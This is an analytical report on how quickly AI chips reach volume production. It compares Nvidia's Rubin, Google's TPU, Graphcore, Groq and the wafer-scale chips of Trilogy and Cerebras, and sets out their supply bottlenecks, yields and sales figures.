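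Several parts caused trouble in the meantime. In *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026), the market research firm TrendForce cut Rubin's expected share of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments in 2026 from 29% to 22%. It cited the time needed to validate the new HBM4 generation of memory, a change of networking chip, much higher power consumption and more demanding liquid cooling. None of these reasons concerns the yield of the processor die. Even 22% now looks optimistic, because Rubin brought in less than a fifth of data-centre revenue in the quarter to October and almost nothing before that.

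Nvidia caused part of the memory delay. Tom's Hardware's *HBM4 mass production delayed as Nvidia pushes memory specs higher* explains that the industry standard for HBM4 begins at 6.4 gigabits per second on each connection, while the target for Rubin and its rivals was 13 or more. Every Rubin GPU needs eight stacks of this memory, so Nvidia had to wait until its suppliers could make fast enough stacks in quantity. The GPU also cannot ship without its heat spreader, a cheap metal lid that carries heat away from the chip, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Rubin, Rubin Ultra platforms facing design spec issues* reports that a change to this part caused another delay.

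Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of volume deliveries, which ended on 25 October 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Nvidia called this the fastest ramp in its history, but it had said the same of Blackwell. The company did not say how many units it sold or at what average price (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Epoch AI estimates that the last Blackwell model sold for $38,000 to $49,000, and at those prices Rubin's revenue would equal 400,000 to 530,000 GPUs. Rubin almost certainly costs more, so the true number is probably lower.

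| | H100 | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | March 2022 | March 2024 | Name in June 2024, full details in January 2026 |
| First shipments | By October 2022 | Samples by October 2024, sales soon after | August 2026 |
| First quarter with about $10 billion or more in sales | To October 2023 (estimate) | To January 2025 | To October 2026 |
| Time from first shipments to the end of that quarter | About 12 months | About 3 months | About 3 months |

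The last row does not show that the hardware became easier to make. H100 sales began before the ChatGPT boom, while Blackwell and Rubin had buyers from the first day. The table also leaves out the work done before first shipments, which is much of the total.

### How the difficulty moved away from the die

Each of the three generations took many months to ramp up, even though the company, the foundry and the software stayed the same. Working with familiar suppliers saves Nvidia from starting again, but those suppliers can't test a part that doesn't exist yet. A new die needs new masks, a new memory stack has to pass its tests at full speed, and a new package has to survive repeated heating. Engineers can only check the complete rack once they have all the parts, and some faults don't appear until then.

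The bottleneck in GPU production has changed over time. Packaging capacity limited H100 supply, while Blackwell had problems first with a mask and the chip's package, then with the rack. For Rubin, the reported problems were memory, networking, power and cooling. SemiAnalysis describes the rack as the new "unit of compute" and notes that Nvidia has taken more control of its design as assembly has become harder.

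Comparing Nvidia's recent products suggests that keeping the old rack speeds up the ramp. The B300, a Blackwell GPU with more memory, went into much the same rack as the B200. It first shipped in mid-2025 and made up two-thirds of Blackwell sales by the quarter to October. Rubin has new chips throughout, but Nvidia built its system on the third version of the existing 72-GPU rack and removed the cables from its trays. Hyperscalers had Vera Rubin running in production in about a month, half the time Blackwell had taken, according to Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*.

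The next rack, Kyber, holds 144 GPU packages and replaces the bundles of cable with a single rigid circuit board. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra slips to 2028* relayed a report in July 2026 that Kyber was running more than 12 months late. In November Nvidia still planned to release Rubin Ultra, the GPU meant for Kyber, in 2027. The reported delay and the planned release are compatible if the GPU ships first in the older rack.

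Nvidia moved fastest when it left most of the system unchanged, which agrees with the lesson that Stephen Squires drew from ILLIAC IV. But four products are a small sample, and Nvidia's suppliers were also gaining experience throughout.

### Guaranteed buyers and reserved capacity

Nvidia's speed also depends on committing more money than most other companies could. In November 2026 its purchase commitments stood at $390 billion and its supply agreements ran to the end of the decade, according to Eastmoney's Chinese account of the earnings call, *英伟达财报电话会* (2026). Nvidia's cost of sales that quarter was about $29 billion, so the commitments would cover more than three years at that rate, or somewhat less than two if sales grow as the company forecasts. Suppliers with orders this large can add production lines before a chip is finished, and Nvidia already has a place in the production queue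 when the chip is ready.

Nvidia can take the risk because its customers order so far ahead. A year earlier it had told investors that it foresaw $500 billion of spending on its most advanced chips over the following 14 months, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). Thinking Machines never had comparable advance demand, even with DARPA's help.

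Even so, Chen (2026) found in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that Nvidia was still short of chips in July, because TSMC had little spare capacity in its newest processes and packaging lines. Some customers are also not ready for delivery. According to Eastmoney, Nvidia allocates scarce systems partly by whether the buyer has a finished site and the money to pay.

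Use also lags behind shipments, though it is hard to say by how much. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted mentions of chips in research papers. It found about 15,300 for the A100, which dates from 2020, about 9,800 for the H100 and H200 together, and only about 900 for the Blackwell family. Papers take months to write, and the companies with the most Blackwell GPUs publish little about how they use them, so the count overstates the delay for leading developers. It is probably more accurate for universities.

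Nvidia's ramp-ups are therefore closer to a best case than a typical one. They show how quickly an incumbent can replace its own product when customers have already ordered the new one and suppliers have set capacity aside. By contrast, OpenAI is a newcomer to chips, and most of the output of its Jalapeño chip, which is about as old as Rubin, is due more than a year after Rubin's first $20 billion quarter.

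## Google's TPU and other chips designed for AI

In 2013 Google had about as little experience making chips as OpenAI had in 2024. But its first TPU was in use in its data centres about 15 months after the project began, roughly half the time OpenAI expects Jalapeño to take, counting from when OpenAI was hiring the team. Google then took about ten years to make TPUs a large part of the world's AI computing power.

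Two other newcomers, the startups Graphcore and Groq, both had AI chips within about three years of their founding, but for years neither sold many.

### Fifteen months to the first TPU

Google's engineers had discussed special hardware for its data centres since 2006, but at first they saw little point because the few programs that would benefit could run almost free on spare servers. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) explains that the engineers changed their minds in 2013 because of a forecast that Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day and neural networks processed the speech. Google started an urgent project to build an inference chip, aiming for ten times as much performance for the money as a GPU, and bought ordinary GPUs for training.

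The 15 months cover design, checking, manufacture and installation. If the factory took the usual six months or so to turn the finished design into chips, the team had at most nine months for everything else, and design alone typically takes at least twice that long. The first chips also worked, and Norman Jouppi, who led the paper, told an interviewer in 2017 that Google had shipped them without changing a mask. The company says it had applications running on them in its data centres within 22 days of the first tests. A serious fault would have added months, so the short schedule was partly luck.

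The design was also quick to check. Most of the arithmetic happens in one block, a grid of 256 by 256 identical units. Each unit multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per tick of the chip's clock. At 700 million ticks a second, the peak speed is

65,536 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

Numbers pass through the grid from one unit to the next, so the chip reads its memory far less often. The control logic takes up only 2% of the die, whereas in a GPU or an ordinary processor it is much larger and harder to design. The TPU has about a dozen instructions, and the server sends them, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them itself.

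Google could keep the arithmetic this simple because the chip only did inference, for which 8-bit whole numbers are usually accurate enough. Almost all training at the time used floating-point numbers. A 16-bit floating-point multiplier needs about six times the area and energy of an 8-bit whole-number multiplier.

Google also deliberately kept the TPU's manufacturing conservative. The chip used a 28-nanometre process, a type that factories had been running since about 2011, while the Intel processors in the same servers were already on 22 nanometres. Its die was at most half the size of Intel's, or about 3.3 square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the simple yield formula gives about 72% working dies at that size, against 45% for the largest dies. The chip used ordinary memory rather than HBM, so it didn't need advanced packaging. Google put it on a card that fitted into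 a hard-disk slot in its existing servers, which Jouppi and colleagues write that they did to reduce the risk of delay.

It also helped that Google was the chip's only customer, because the design team knew exactly what the chip had to run. Six programs were representative of 95% of the neural-network inference in Google's data centres, and each took between 100 and 1,500 lines of code in TensorFlow, Google's own software for neural networks. A company selling chips to outside customers would have had to support whatever programs those customers used.

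The hurry made the chip slower than it could have been. The team left out circuits for skipping multiplications by zero, and the memory was too slow, so four of the six programs spent much of their time waiting for data. With the memory of Nvidia's K80 GPU, the TPU would have been about three times as fast in practice. Even without it, the TPU ran the six programs 15 to 30 times as fast, on average, as the K80 or the Intel processor. Those results come from the chip's designers, who compared it only with hardware available in 2015. Nvidia replied that its P40 GPU, released in 2016, could handle twice as many inferences per second as the TPU, although the P40 was rated at 250 watts and the TPU at 75. The TPU's lead in raw speed was therefore short, but Google had already installed its chips by the time that lead ended.

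The 15 months end at first delivery to a user, and Google has not published how many TPUs it had installed by then. The 15-month figure is good evidence of how quickly a newcomer can get a simple chip into use, but it provides almost no information about the ramp-up that followed.

### From Google's own servers to a million chips for Anthropic

Google announced the second TPU in May 2017. Google added floating-point arithmetic and HBM so that the chip could train models as well as run them, and linked 256 of the chips into one system. The largest systems grew to 1,024 chips with the third generation in 2018, 4,096 with the fourth in 2021 and 9,216 with the seventh, called Ironwood, in 2025. One Ironwood chip can perform about 50 times as many 8-bit operations per second as the original TPU. Google gradually adopted most of the difficult technologies that the first team had avoided, including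 advanced packaging, liquid cooling and custom networks, and the TPU became roughly as hard to make as a GPU.

Google began renting TPUs to outside customers through its cloud service in February 2018. Switching took work because most AI developers had written their programs for Nvidia's GPUs, but some large customers did it. Apple, for example, used TPUs to train the language models it released in 2024. The research firm TechInsights estimated that Google made about 2 million TPUs in 2023, eight years after the first ones went into service. It estimated that Nvidia shipped about 3.8 million data-centre GPUs that year, although many of the TPUs were smaller chips than Nvidia's best.

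In October 2025 Google agreed to supply the AI developer Anthropic with up to a million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. Part of the supply comes through Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips. CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings* reports that in December 2025 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, identified Anthropic as the previously unnamed customer behind a $10 billion order and said it had since ordered another $11 billion worth. Broadcom delivers the chips in complete racks. SemiAnalysis estimated at the time that the first order would buy about 400,000 chips, or $25,000 per chip, including its share of the rack. At that price the two orders would cover 840,000 chips, and Anthropic planned to rent others from Google. Broadcom expected to deliver the second order in late 2026, about a year after Anthropic placed it. Making a chip with a settled design takes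 only four to six months, so part of the wait was probably for factory capacity or data centres.

Estimates of the TPU's share of the world's AI computing power are rough because Google, according to Epoch AI, still makes the chips primarily for its own use and so doesn't report sales that would show how many there are. In its *AI Chip Sales* data at the start of 2026, Epoch AI attributed more than 60% of the total computing power to Nvidia's chips and most of the rest to Google's and Amazon's, so TPUs may account for a fifth to a quarter. Morgan Stanley forecast in late 2025 that TPU production would reach 5 million in 2027 and 7 million in 2028.

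Whether Google can reach such numbers depends on factories it shares with its competitors. The sixth TPU generation used TSMC's 5-nanometre process, and Ironwood uses the 3-nanometre one. SemiAnalysis identifies the supply of 3-nanometre wafers as one of the tightest limits on the industry. Meanwhile, financial analysts have roughly doubled their forecasts of Google's capital spending for 2026.

### What Broadcom says is in short supply

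Google decides how a TPU works. Broadcom helps turn that design into a layout that a factory can use, supplies the circuits that move data on and off the chip, and arranges production at TSMC. Broadcom's managers see the shortages firsthand, but they have described them differently at different times.

Broadcom said on its December 2025 earnings call that it had met no shortage of silicon at TSMC so far, though it was building a plant in Singapore to do some of its own advanced packaging, according to a summary by VectorShift. By March 2026, Tan was telling investors that the company had secured wafers, HBM and substrates (the base layers of chip packages) through 2028, TrendForce reports. Later that month, Natarajan Ramachandran, a director of product marketing at Broadcom, gave journalists in Taipei a much gloomier account. He said he would have described TSMC's capacity as "infinite" a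 few years earlier, but now it had "kind of choked the supply chain in 2026". Reuters' *Broadcom flags supply constraints, says TSMC capacity a bottleneck* (2026) has the fullest account of the wafer problem.

Ramachandran also named lasers and printed circuit boards as bottlenecks, Taiwan News reported. Data centres need both for optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back for the fibre links between machines. The wait for the transceivers' small circuit boards had grown from about six weeks to about six months, according to Longport. These parts are cheap compared with a TPU, but a large training system can't run without the network that depends on them.

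Tan and Ramachandran could both be right, because a company can have enough wafers reserved for its existing orders and still be unable to get more for new ones. Tan was also reassuring shareholders, while Ramachandran works in a division that makes networking chips and would notice a laser shortage sooner than most.

By the latest earnings call, on 2 September 2026, Tan was more worried about whether Broadcom's customers would put extra chips to use on time. "We can ship significantly more," he told analysts, according to Millward (2026) in *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Broadcom (2026) forecast revenue of about $34.8 billion for the quarter to 1 November, and some analysts found the company's outlook cautious. Tan said Broadcom would raise its forecast if it could secure more supply, so factory capacity still mattered. On another occasion he called capital, rather than memory chips, the biggest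 constraint ahead, according to KSL's *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*.

The shortages that Ramachandran described seem to have continued. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) still listed optical parts and circuit boards as current limits, and forecast tight supplies of wafers and packaging through 2027 and 2028. Broadcom's next call is due on 9 December 2026.

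### Graphcore and Groq

Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles founded Graphcore in Bristol, England, in 2016. Its first chip, which it called an intelligence processing unit (IPU), reached early customers in 2018. The IPU had more than a thousand small processors, each with its own memory beside it on the die. A second version followed in 2020, made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process, with a die about as large as a lithography machine can print. Investors put roughly $700 million into the company and at the end of 2020 valued it at $2.8 billion.

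Graphcore's revenue was only about $5 million in 2021 and $2.7 million in 2022, when it lost about $205 million. The Japanese investment company SoftBank bought it in July 2024, reportedly for around $600 million, which is less than investors had put into it.

Graphcore's 2022 revenue gives a rough idea of how few chips it sold. Its basic product, a box with four second-generation IPUs, launched at $32,450. At that price, the year's entire revenue would have paid for 83 boxes, or about 330 chips. A wafer has room for roughly 65 of these dies, so even if half of them failed, TSMC could have made the year's supply from about ten wafers. Discounts would raise the number of chips and revenue from cloud services would lower it, but no plausible correction would make it large enough to strain a factory.

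Jonathan Ross, who had worked on the first TPU, founded Groq in California in the same year. Groq announced its chip in 2019 and supplied early customers from 2020. The American foundry GlobalFoundries made it on an older 14-nanometre process. The chip had no HBM, only 230 megabytes of very fast memory on the die. The fast memory made it unusually quick at producing text, but there was so little of it that a large model had to be spread over many chips. Groq used 576 chips to run a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which would fit on two H100s.

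In 2023 Groq had revenue of about $3.4 million. Early the next year it opened an online service that ran publicly available models on its chips, and hundreds of thousands of developers signed up within months. The company planned to have 108,000 chips installed by the end of March 2025. Groq no longer lacked demand, but in mid-2025 it reportedly cut its revenue forecast for the year from more than $2 billion to $500 million, and blamed a lack of data-centre space. That December Nvidia agreed to pay a reported $20 billion to license Groq's technology, and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff. A few months later Nvidia announced its own server racks with chips designed by Groq.

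| | First TPU | Graphcore | Groq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2013 | 2016 | 2016 |
| First delivery to a user | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 |
| Scale | About 2 million TPUs of later generations made in 2023 (estimate) | Revenue of $2.7 million in 2022 | Revenue of $3.4 million in 2023 |
| Outcome | Google now supplies outside customers as well | Sold to SoftBank in 2024 | Technology licensed to Nvidia in 2025 |

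### Software and buyers, or factories

A lack of manufacturing capacity is a poor explanation for what held back Graphcore, or Groq until 2024. Startups limited by manufacturing should have had orders they couldn't fill, but Graphcore's revenue fell by almost half in a single year. Neither company's chip needed HBM or CoWoS packaging, the two parts in shortest supply during the boom that followed ChatGPT, and Groq didn't use TSMC.

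Software is a better explanation. A customer who wanted to use an IPU had to adapt programs written for Nvidia's GPUs and find engineers to maintain them. Groq's history is close to a test of how much this mattered. Its online service used the same chip from the same factory, but developers no longer had to program the chip or buy any, and a product that had hardly sold in four years became popular within weeks. However, some of those customers might have come anyway, because good open models had only recently appeared and interest in chatbots was growing everywhere.

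Buyers may also have decided that the chips were not good enough. Both companies had settled on designs with a lot of memory on the die before anyone knew how big language models would get. As models grew, customers needed more and more of these chips just to hold the parameters, while a single GPU with HBM could hold far more.

Manufacturing did matter indirectly. A new chip on an advanced process costs a great deal to design and tape out, and a company with $3 million in sales has to raise the money from investors each time. It also can't reserve factory space years ahead as Nvidia does. If a large customer had suddenly wanted a million IPUs, Graphcore might well have met the same limits as everyone else, but it never received such an order.

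### The short first step and the long second one

Guaranteed demand may help explain why Google took only 15 months. The company did not have to find investors or persuade anyone to try the chip, and it could install TPUs as soon as they worked. But other companies with plenty of demand have been much slower. Microsoft reportedly began work on its first AI chip in 2019 and announced it in November 2023. Meta tested an inference chip on a small scale, abandoned it in 2022 and bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs. OpenAI could use every Jalapeño it can get, and it is also taking much longer than Google did.

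Microsoft's and OpenAI's chips both have very large dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and both are made with advanced processes. The first TPU had none of these complications. Its simplicity probably explains more of how quickly Google deployed it than the guaranteed customer does. The two are hard to separate, though, since Google had to know which programs would run on the chip to make it so simple. Today's models need far more memory, so a developer who repeated the 2013 approach would probably produce a chip too weak to be worth installing.

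Guaranteed demand seems to have mattered more afterwards. Google could pay for a second, third and fourth generation of the TPU whether or not anyone outside the company wanted them, and it kept improving the TPU for years before the market for AI chips became large. Graphcore needed outside customers once it had reached its second generation.

For most of the ten years that followed, neither Google nor anyone else had a use for millions of AI chips, so the period doesn't show how long a ramp-up takes. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year, half of it is always less than a year old, and chips made more than five years ago provide only about 3%. The TPU's share in 2026 therefore depends almost entirely on what Google has ordered in the last few years. A company with a proven chip and enough money could in principle go from a small share to a large one in two or three years.

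A newcomer with a better chip would still need manufacturers with spare capacity, however. Google's first TPU required only a modest number of small chips, made on a process that was no longer the newest. In 2026, a newcomer would probably want TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and would compete with Nvidia and Google for all three.

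## Wafer-scale chips, from Trilogy to Cerebras

Cerebras, a company in Sunnyvale, California, makes a single processor from a whole wafer. In the prospectus for its stock listing, Cerebras (2026) gives the chip's area as 58 times that of one die in Nvidia's B200. The chip doesn't use TSMC's newest process, and it avoids two of the industry's worst shortages because it needs neither HBM nor CoWoS packaging. Even so, by early 2026, ten years after the company began, Cerebras and its customers probably had only about a thousand of the chips in use, while Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs in about a year.

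### Why chipmakers cut up wafers

Factories cut each wafer into dies, and builders of large computers then wire many of those dies together again. Signals between packages take longer and use more energy than signals within a die. In the 1970s and 1980s, several companies tried to avoid this by keeping the wafer in one piece, an approach called wafer-scale integration. Texas Instruments and ITT were among them, but neither released a product.

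The main obstacle was defects. Cerebras's chip measures 21.5 cm on each side, giving it an area of about 462 square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, it will have about 46 defects on average. The simple yield formula puts the chance of having none at exp(−46), or roughly 1 in 100 billion billion. Real defects cluster, which improves the odds, but not nearly enough to make defect-free chips practical.

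A wafer-scale chip therefore has to work despite defects. Makers of memory chips had already learned how to achieve this. A memory chip consists of millions of identical cells, so the manufacturer can add spare rows and connect them in place of faulty ones. An ordinary processor is harder to repair because it has many different circuits, and each needs its own kind of spare.

### Trilogy, 1980 to 1985

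Gene Amdahl had already built Amdahl Corporation, a successful company that sold mainframes that could run IBM's software. In 1980 he left to start Trilogy with his son Carl and Clifford Madden. They raised about $230 million, more than any Silicon Valley startup before them, partly from computer makers such as Digital Equipment and Groupe Bull. Trilogy planned to build a mainframe faster and cheaper than IBM's, using a few giant chips in place of many circuit boards.

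Each Trilogy chip would be 2.5 inches (6.4 cm) square, about as large as would fit on the wafers of the time. Factories could then reliably make chips about a quarter of an inch on each side, so Trilogy's would have a hundred times the area. Even at one defect per square centimetre, an optimistic figure for the early 1980s, each would have had about 40 defects. Cerebras's chip today has only slightly more, on more than ten times the area.

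Trilogy's solution was to make three copies of every critical circuit. A test compared the three, and a laser disconnected any copy that disagreed with the other two. This took three times as much silicon, and it failed wherever two of the three copies were bad. Suppose a chip has 1,000 such circuits. If 1% of the copies are faulty, about 74% of the chips will work. If 3% are faulty, only about 7% will. A factory with a new process could easily have a fault rate that high, and Trilogy's redundancy proved too weak to give a reasonable yield.

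Printing was also less precise across such a large area, so Trilogy had to make the transistors bigger, which made the chip less dense and slower than planned. The copper and plastic layers that connected the chips tended to peel apart, and Trilogy had no automated way to repair bad solder joints. A winter storm damaged the company's own factory during construction. Amdahl was in a car accident that led to a long lawsuit, and Madden died of a brain tumour.

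Even so, manufacturing was improving by 1983, when Trilogy raised $60 million on the stock market. Often three or all four quarters of a chip worked. But by then ordinary chips were clearly going to offer similar performance within a year or two. Trilogy gave up on the computer in mid-1984 and spent its last $70 million at the end of 1985 buying another computer maker, Elxsi. Amdahl reportedly concluded that wafer-scale chips would need a yield of 99.99%, and that the industry would not reach it for a hundred years.

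Low yield was only one reason Trilogy failed. It might have had a working product after another two years, but by then the product would have been obsolete, much as Thinking Machines' custom processors were a decade later. Digital Equipment bought Trilogy's connection and cooling technology for $10 million, and years later the copper and plastic layers in that technology limited how many mainframes Digital could ship.

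A British company, Anamartic, did get a wafer-scale product working in 1989. The product was memory, where redundancy is easiest, but the company could not get enough wafers and closed in 1992.

### How Cerebras made the idea work

Andrew Feldman and four colleagues from an earlier server company incorporated Cerebras in April 2016. They had two advantages over Trilogy. TSMC could make their wafers, so they did not have to build a factory, and neural networks run well on many identical processors.

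That second advantage is the basis of the design. According to Huxiu's *Cerebras的故事* (2026), a Chinese account with much of the engineering detail, the third and current version of the chip, WSE-3, has about 970,000 small cores, each with its own memory, and the company uses 900,000 of them. Each core covers about 0.05 square millimetres, so a typical defect ruins only that area. If 46 defects hit 46 different cores, the chip loses 0.005% of its cores. The same defects would ruin more than half of the dies on a wafer of GPUs if the GPUs had no redundancy.

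After the wafer leaves the factory, tests identify the bad cores and Cerebras shuts them down. Spare links then connect the cores on either side of each gap and bring in a spare core, so that software still runs on a complete, regular grid. About 7% of the cores are spares, whereas two-thirds of Trilogy's critical circuits were extra copies. The Cerebras chip still has about 1,500 times as many spares as expected defects. The designers probably needed so many because a spare is only useful close to the fault, and because they also had to allow for bad patches and slow cores.

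Huxiu adds that Cerebras orders special masks for each batch of wafers to avoid that batch's defects. This can only be part of the method, because random defects fall in different places on every wafer, and a shared mask can only correct faults common to the whole batch.

The next problem was connecting the parts of the chip. The chip is far too big for a single exposure, so TSMC prints the same pattern 84 times to cover it. TSMC normally leaves empty strips between the patterns, where a saw cuts the wafer into dies. Cerebras and TSMC developed a way to run wires across those strips during ordinary processing, which joins the 84 dies into one. TSMC could otherwise use its existing 16-nanometre process for the first chip, 7-nanometre for the second and 5-nanometre for the third.

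Power, cooling and mounting took the most invention:

- **Power.** The chip draws more than 20,000 watts at about 1 volt, which means more than 20,000 amperes. Bringing that much current in from the edges would waste much of it on the way to the middle. Huxiu describes 84 custom power modules, which matches one for each printed pattern.
- **Cooling.** Huxiu gives the total heat as 25 kilowatts, or about 54 watts per square centimetre. That is less than for OpenAI's Jalapeño, which at its rated power gives off up to about 90. But water that flowed across the whole chip would be warm before it reached the other side, so Cerebras had to design its own cooling plate.
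- **Mounting.** Heat makes silicon and circuit boards expand unevenly, as in Blackwell's packages, and the mismatch grows with size. Across this chip it is seven or eight times as large as across the biggest ordinary die, enough to crack the silicon or break the contacts. Cerebras put a flexible connector between the two and built a tool that tightens 40 screws at once, so that the pressure stays even.

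The founders write in the prospectus that they "failed for a long time." The first chip ran in July 2019, and Cerebras announced it the next month. By then, according to Huxiu, the company had spent nearly $200 million, at a rate that reached $8 million a month. Trilogy seems to have spent about $160 million (roughly $400 million in 2019 prices) before it gave up, and a good part of that went on a factory.

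Cerebras shipped its first complete system in 2020, four years after it was incorporated. Graphcore and Groq, which started the same year with chips of ordinary size, took two and four years respectively. Once a foundry could supply the wafers, a startup therefore did not need much longer to deliver a wafer-scale chip to a first customer than to deliver a conventional one.

### Sales from 2020 to 2025

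The first buyers were mostly government laboratories and drug companies, which used the machines for scientific simulations as well as AI. Cerebras had little revenue until 2023. That July G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, agreed to pay about $100 million for the first of up to nine supercomputers. It had 54 million cores, which implies about 64 Cerebras systems at roughly $1.6 million each. Cerebras said it would sell the next generation at the same price, so dividing each year's revenue by $1.6 million gives a rough estimate of how many systems it sold. The estimates for 2024 and 2025 count only hardware revenue.

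| Year | Revenue | Gross margin | Systems sold (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $24.6 million | 12% | Up to 16 |
| 2023 | $78.7 million | 33% | Up to 50 |
| 2024 | $290.3 million | 42% | About 140 |
| 2025 | $510.0 million | 39% | About 230 |

The total number of systems can also be estimated from the more than 100 exaflops of computing power that Cerebras reports in use (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). The current system, the CS-3, can do up to 0.125 exaflops, and its predecessor about half that. So there were at least 800 systems if all were CS-3s, and perhaps twice as many if most were older. This is higher than the estimate from sales figures, probably because Cerebras kept several hundred systems for its own cloud service.

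Since the second estimate includes the cloud systems, TSMC probably supplied roughly 800 to 1,600 good wafers over several years. Nvidia's 3 million Blackwell GPUs contain 6 million large dies, which would fill more than 90,000 wafers even if every die worked.

Cerebras depended heavily on a few buyers. G42 accounted for 85% of revenue in 2024. Its share fell to 24% in 2025, but another 62% came from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, which Cerebras treats as a related party of G42 in its accounts. Together they accounted for 86% of that year's revenue. All other customers spent about $71 million, up from about $44 million in 2024.

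### What held volume back

Yield is probably the weakest explanation, though it is the one most people would expect. In 2021 Cerebras claimed a yield of 100% for its second chip. It now tells investors that wafer yield varies and that it has to allow for some waste. Both statements could be true if a wafer almost always survives its random defects but sometimes breaks or fails for another reason. In any case, a wafer on an advanced process costs about $20,000, or little more than 1% of the price of a system, so Cerebras could have thrown away half its wafers with little effect on its costs. A few hundred extra wafers would also have been a tiny order for TSMC.

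Assembly mattered more. In 2022 Cerebras's costs came to 88% of its revenue, or about $1.4 million per system at the estimated price. By 2025 hardware costs were down to 57% of hardware revenue, or about $0.9 million per system. Most of that money must have gone on things other than the wafer, such as the power supply, cooling, testing and labour. Assembly was expensive and slow to improve, and it might well have limited output if Cerebras had received an order for thousands of machines, but there is little sign that it stopped the company from filling the orders it could get. Revenue more than tripled in 2023 and nearly quadrupled in 2024, when G42 was buying. G42's advance payments also helped Cerebras pay for parts.

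The design's limited memory probably put some buyers off. Fast memory takes up about half of the chip's area but holds only 44 gigabytes, compared with 288 for one of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 23 wafers, or about $36 million worth of systems. The wafers also exchange data slowly. All 84 patterns have to be identical, so a fast external connection would take up space in every pattern, although only those near the edge could use it. Huxiu puts the chip's total external bandwidth at 150 gigabytes per second, less than a sixth of a single Nvidia GPU's.

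Cerebras's small memory makes large models expensive to run on its hardware, but it doesn't make them slow. In an independent test in May 2025, Cerebras ran a model with 400 billion parameters at more than 2,500 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, against about 1,000 for Blackwell. Huxiu argues that the small memory makes Cerebras fast only with small models. Its example is GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and which can write more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware. According to Huxiu, the model has 120 billion parameters and fits into one wafer's 44 gigabytes of memory. That would leave less than three bits per parameter, while developers usually use at least four, so OpenAI probably spreads the model over several wafers.

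The shortage of memory on Cerebras's chip may get worse. The chip's memory grew from 18 to 40 gigabytes between the first and second generations, but only to 44 in the third, because memory cells have almost stopped shrinking. Moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process would not help, because its memory cells are no smaller than those of the 5-nanometre process.

The remaining explanation is weak demand. The founders write that "the market wasn't ready" for their first two generations and that GPUs "were not yet the bottleneck." The sales figures support them, although founders have a reason to blame the market rather than the product. From 2020 to 2022 any AI developer could have ordered a wafer-scale machine, but hardly any did. Buyers had to move their programs off Nvidia's software, as Graphcore's customers did, and pay well over a million dollars for a machine whose main advantage was speed.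 Few people needed very fast answers from AI until they began using it for long reasoning and writing software.

Cerebras opened an online inference service in August 2024, which let customers try the chips without buying one. Groq had become popular within weeks of doing the same, but Cerebras's revenue from cloud and other services grew only from $78 million in 2024 to $152 million in 2025. Low demand therefore explains most of the small volume up to 2025, and demand was low partly because the chips were expensive and had limited memory. Before 2019, manufacturing caused most of the delay because nobody knew how to mount and cool the chip.

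### OpenAI's order and the expansion of 2026

In December 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras, in a deal that Cerebras values at more than $20 billion. Cerebras has to install the capacity in stages from 2026 to 2028, and OpenAI can add another 1,250 megawatts by the end of 2030. At 25 kilowatts per chip, 750 megawatts would power up to 30,000 wafer-scale chips, or about 10,000 a year. That is around 30 times as many as the company had in use before.

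OpenAI is also financing part of the ramp-up. It lent Cerebras $1 billion for engineering, manufacturing and data centres, and charges no interest on whatever Cerebras repays in computing capacity. In return, OpenAI received the right to buy up to 33.4 million shares for almost nothing, though it can buy most of them only as Cerebras delivers. If Cerebras misses its deadlines, OpenAI can cancel some or all of the contract.

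Cerebras raised more money from the stock market, though later than planned. It first applied for a listing in September 2024 and withdrew the application in October 2025 (Renaissance Capital, *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO*, 2026). Huxiu attributes the delay to a US government review of G42's involvement. In May 2026, Cerebras sold 30 million shares at $185 each, for $5.55 billion. Its first results after the listing put the total at $6.4 billion (Cerebras, 2026), and the difference matches the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy.

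In July Cerebras and its contract manufacturer, Flex, announced plans to increase output of CS-3 systems about sevenfold during 2026. ServerNews' *Cerebras увеличит выпуск ИИ-систем CS-3 в США* (2026) reports that Flex is adding production lines, automated test stations and staff at its plant in Milpitas, California. Each system needs special tools, precise calibration and long tests, which ordinary servers rarely need. If Cerebras built between 230 and 430 systems in 2025, a sevenfold increase would bring output to roughly 1,600 to 3,000 a year. That would be a very fast ramp-up, but OpenAI's contract requires several times as many systems.

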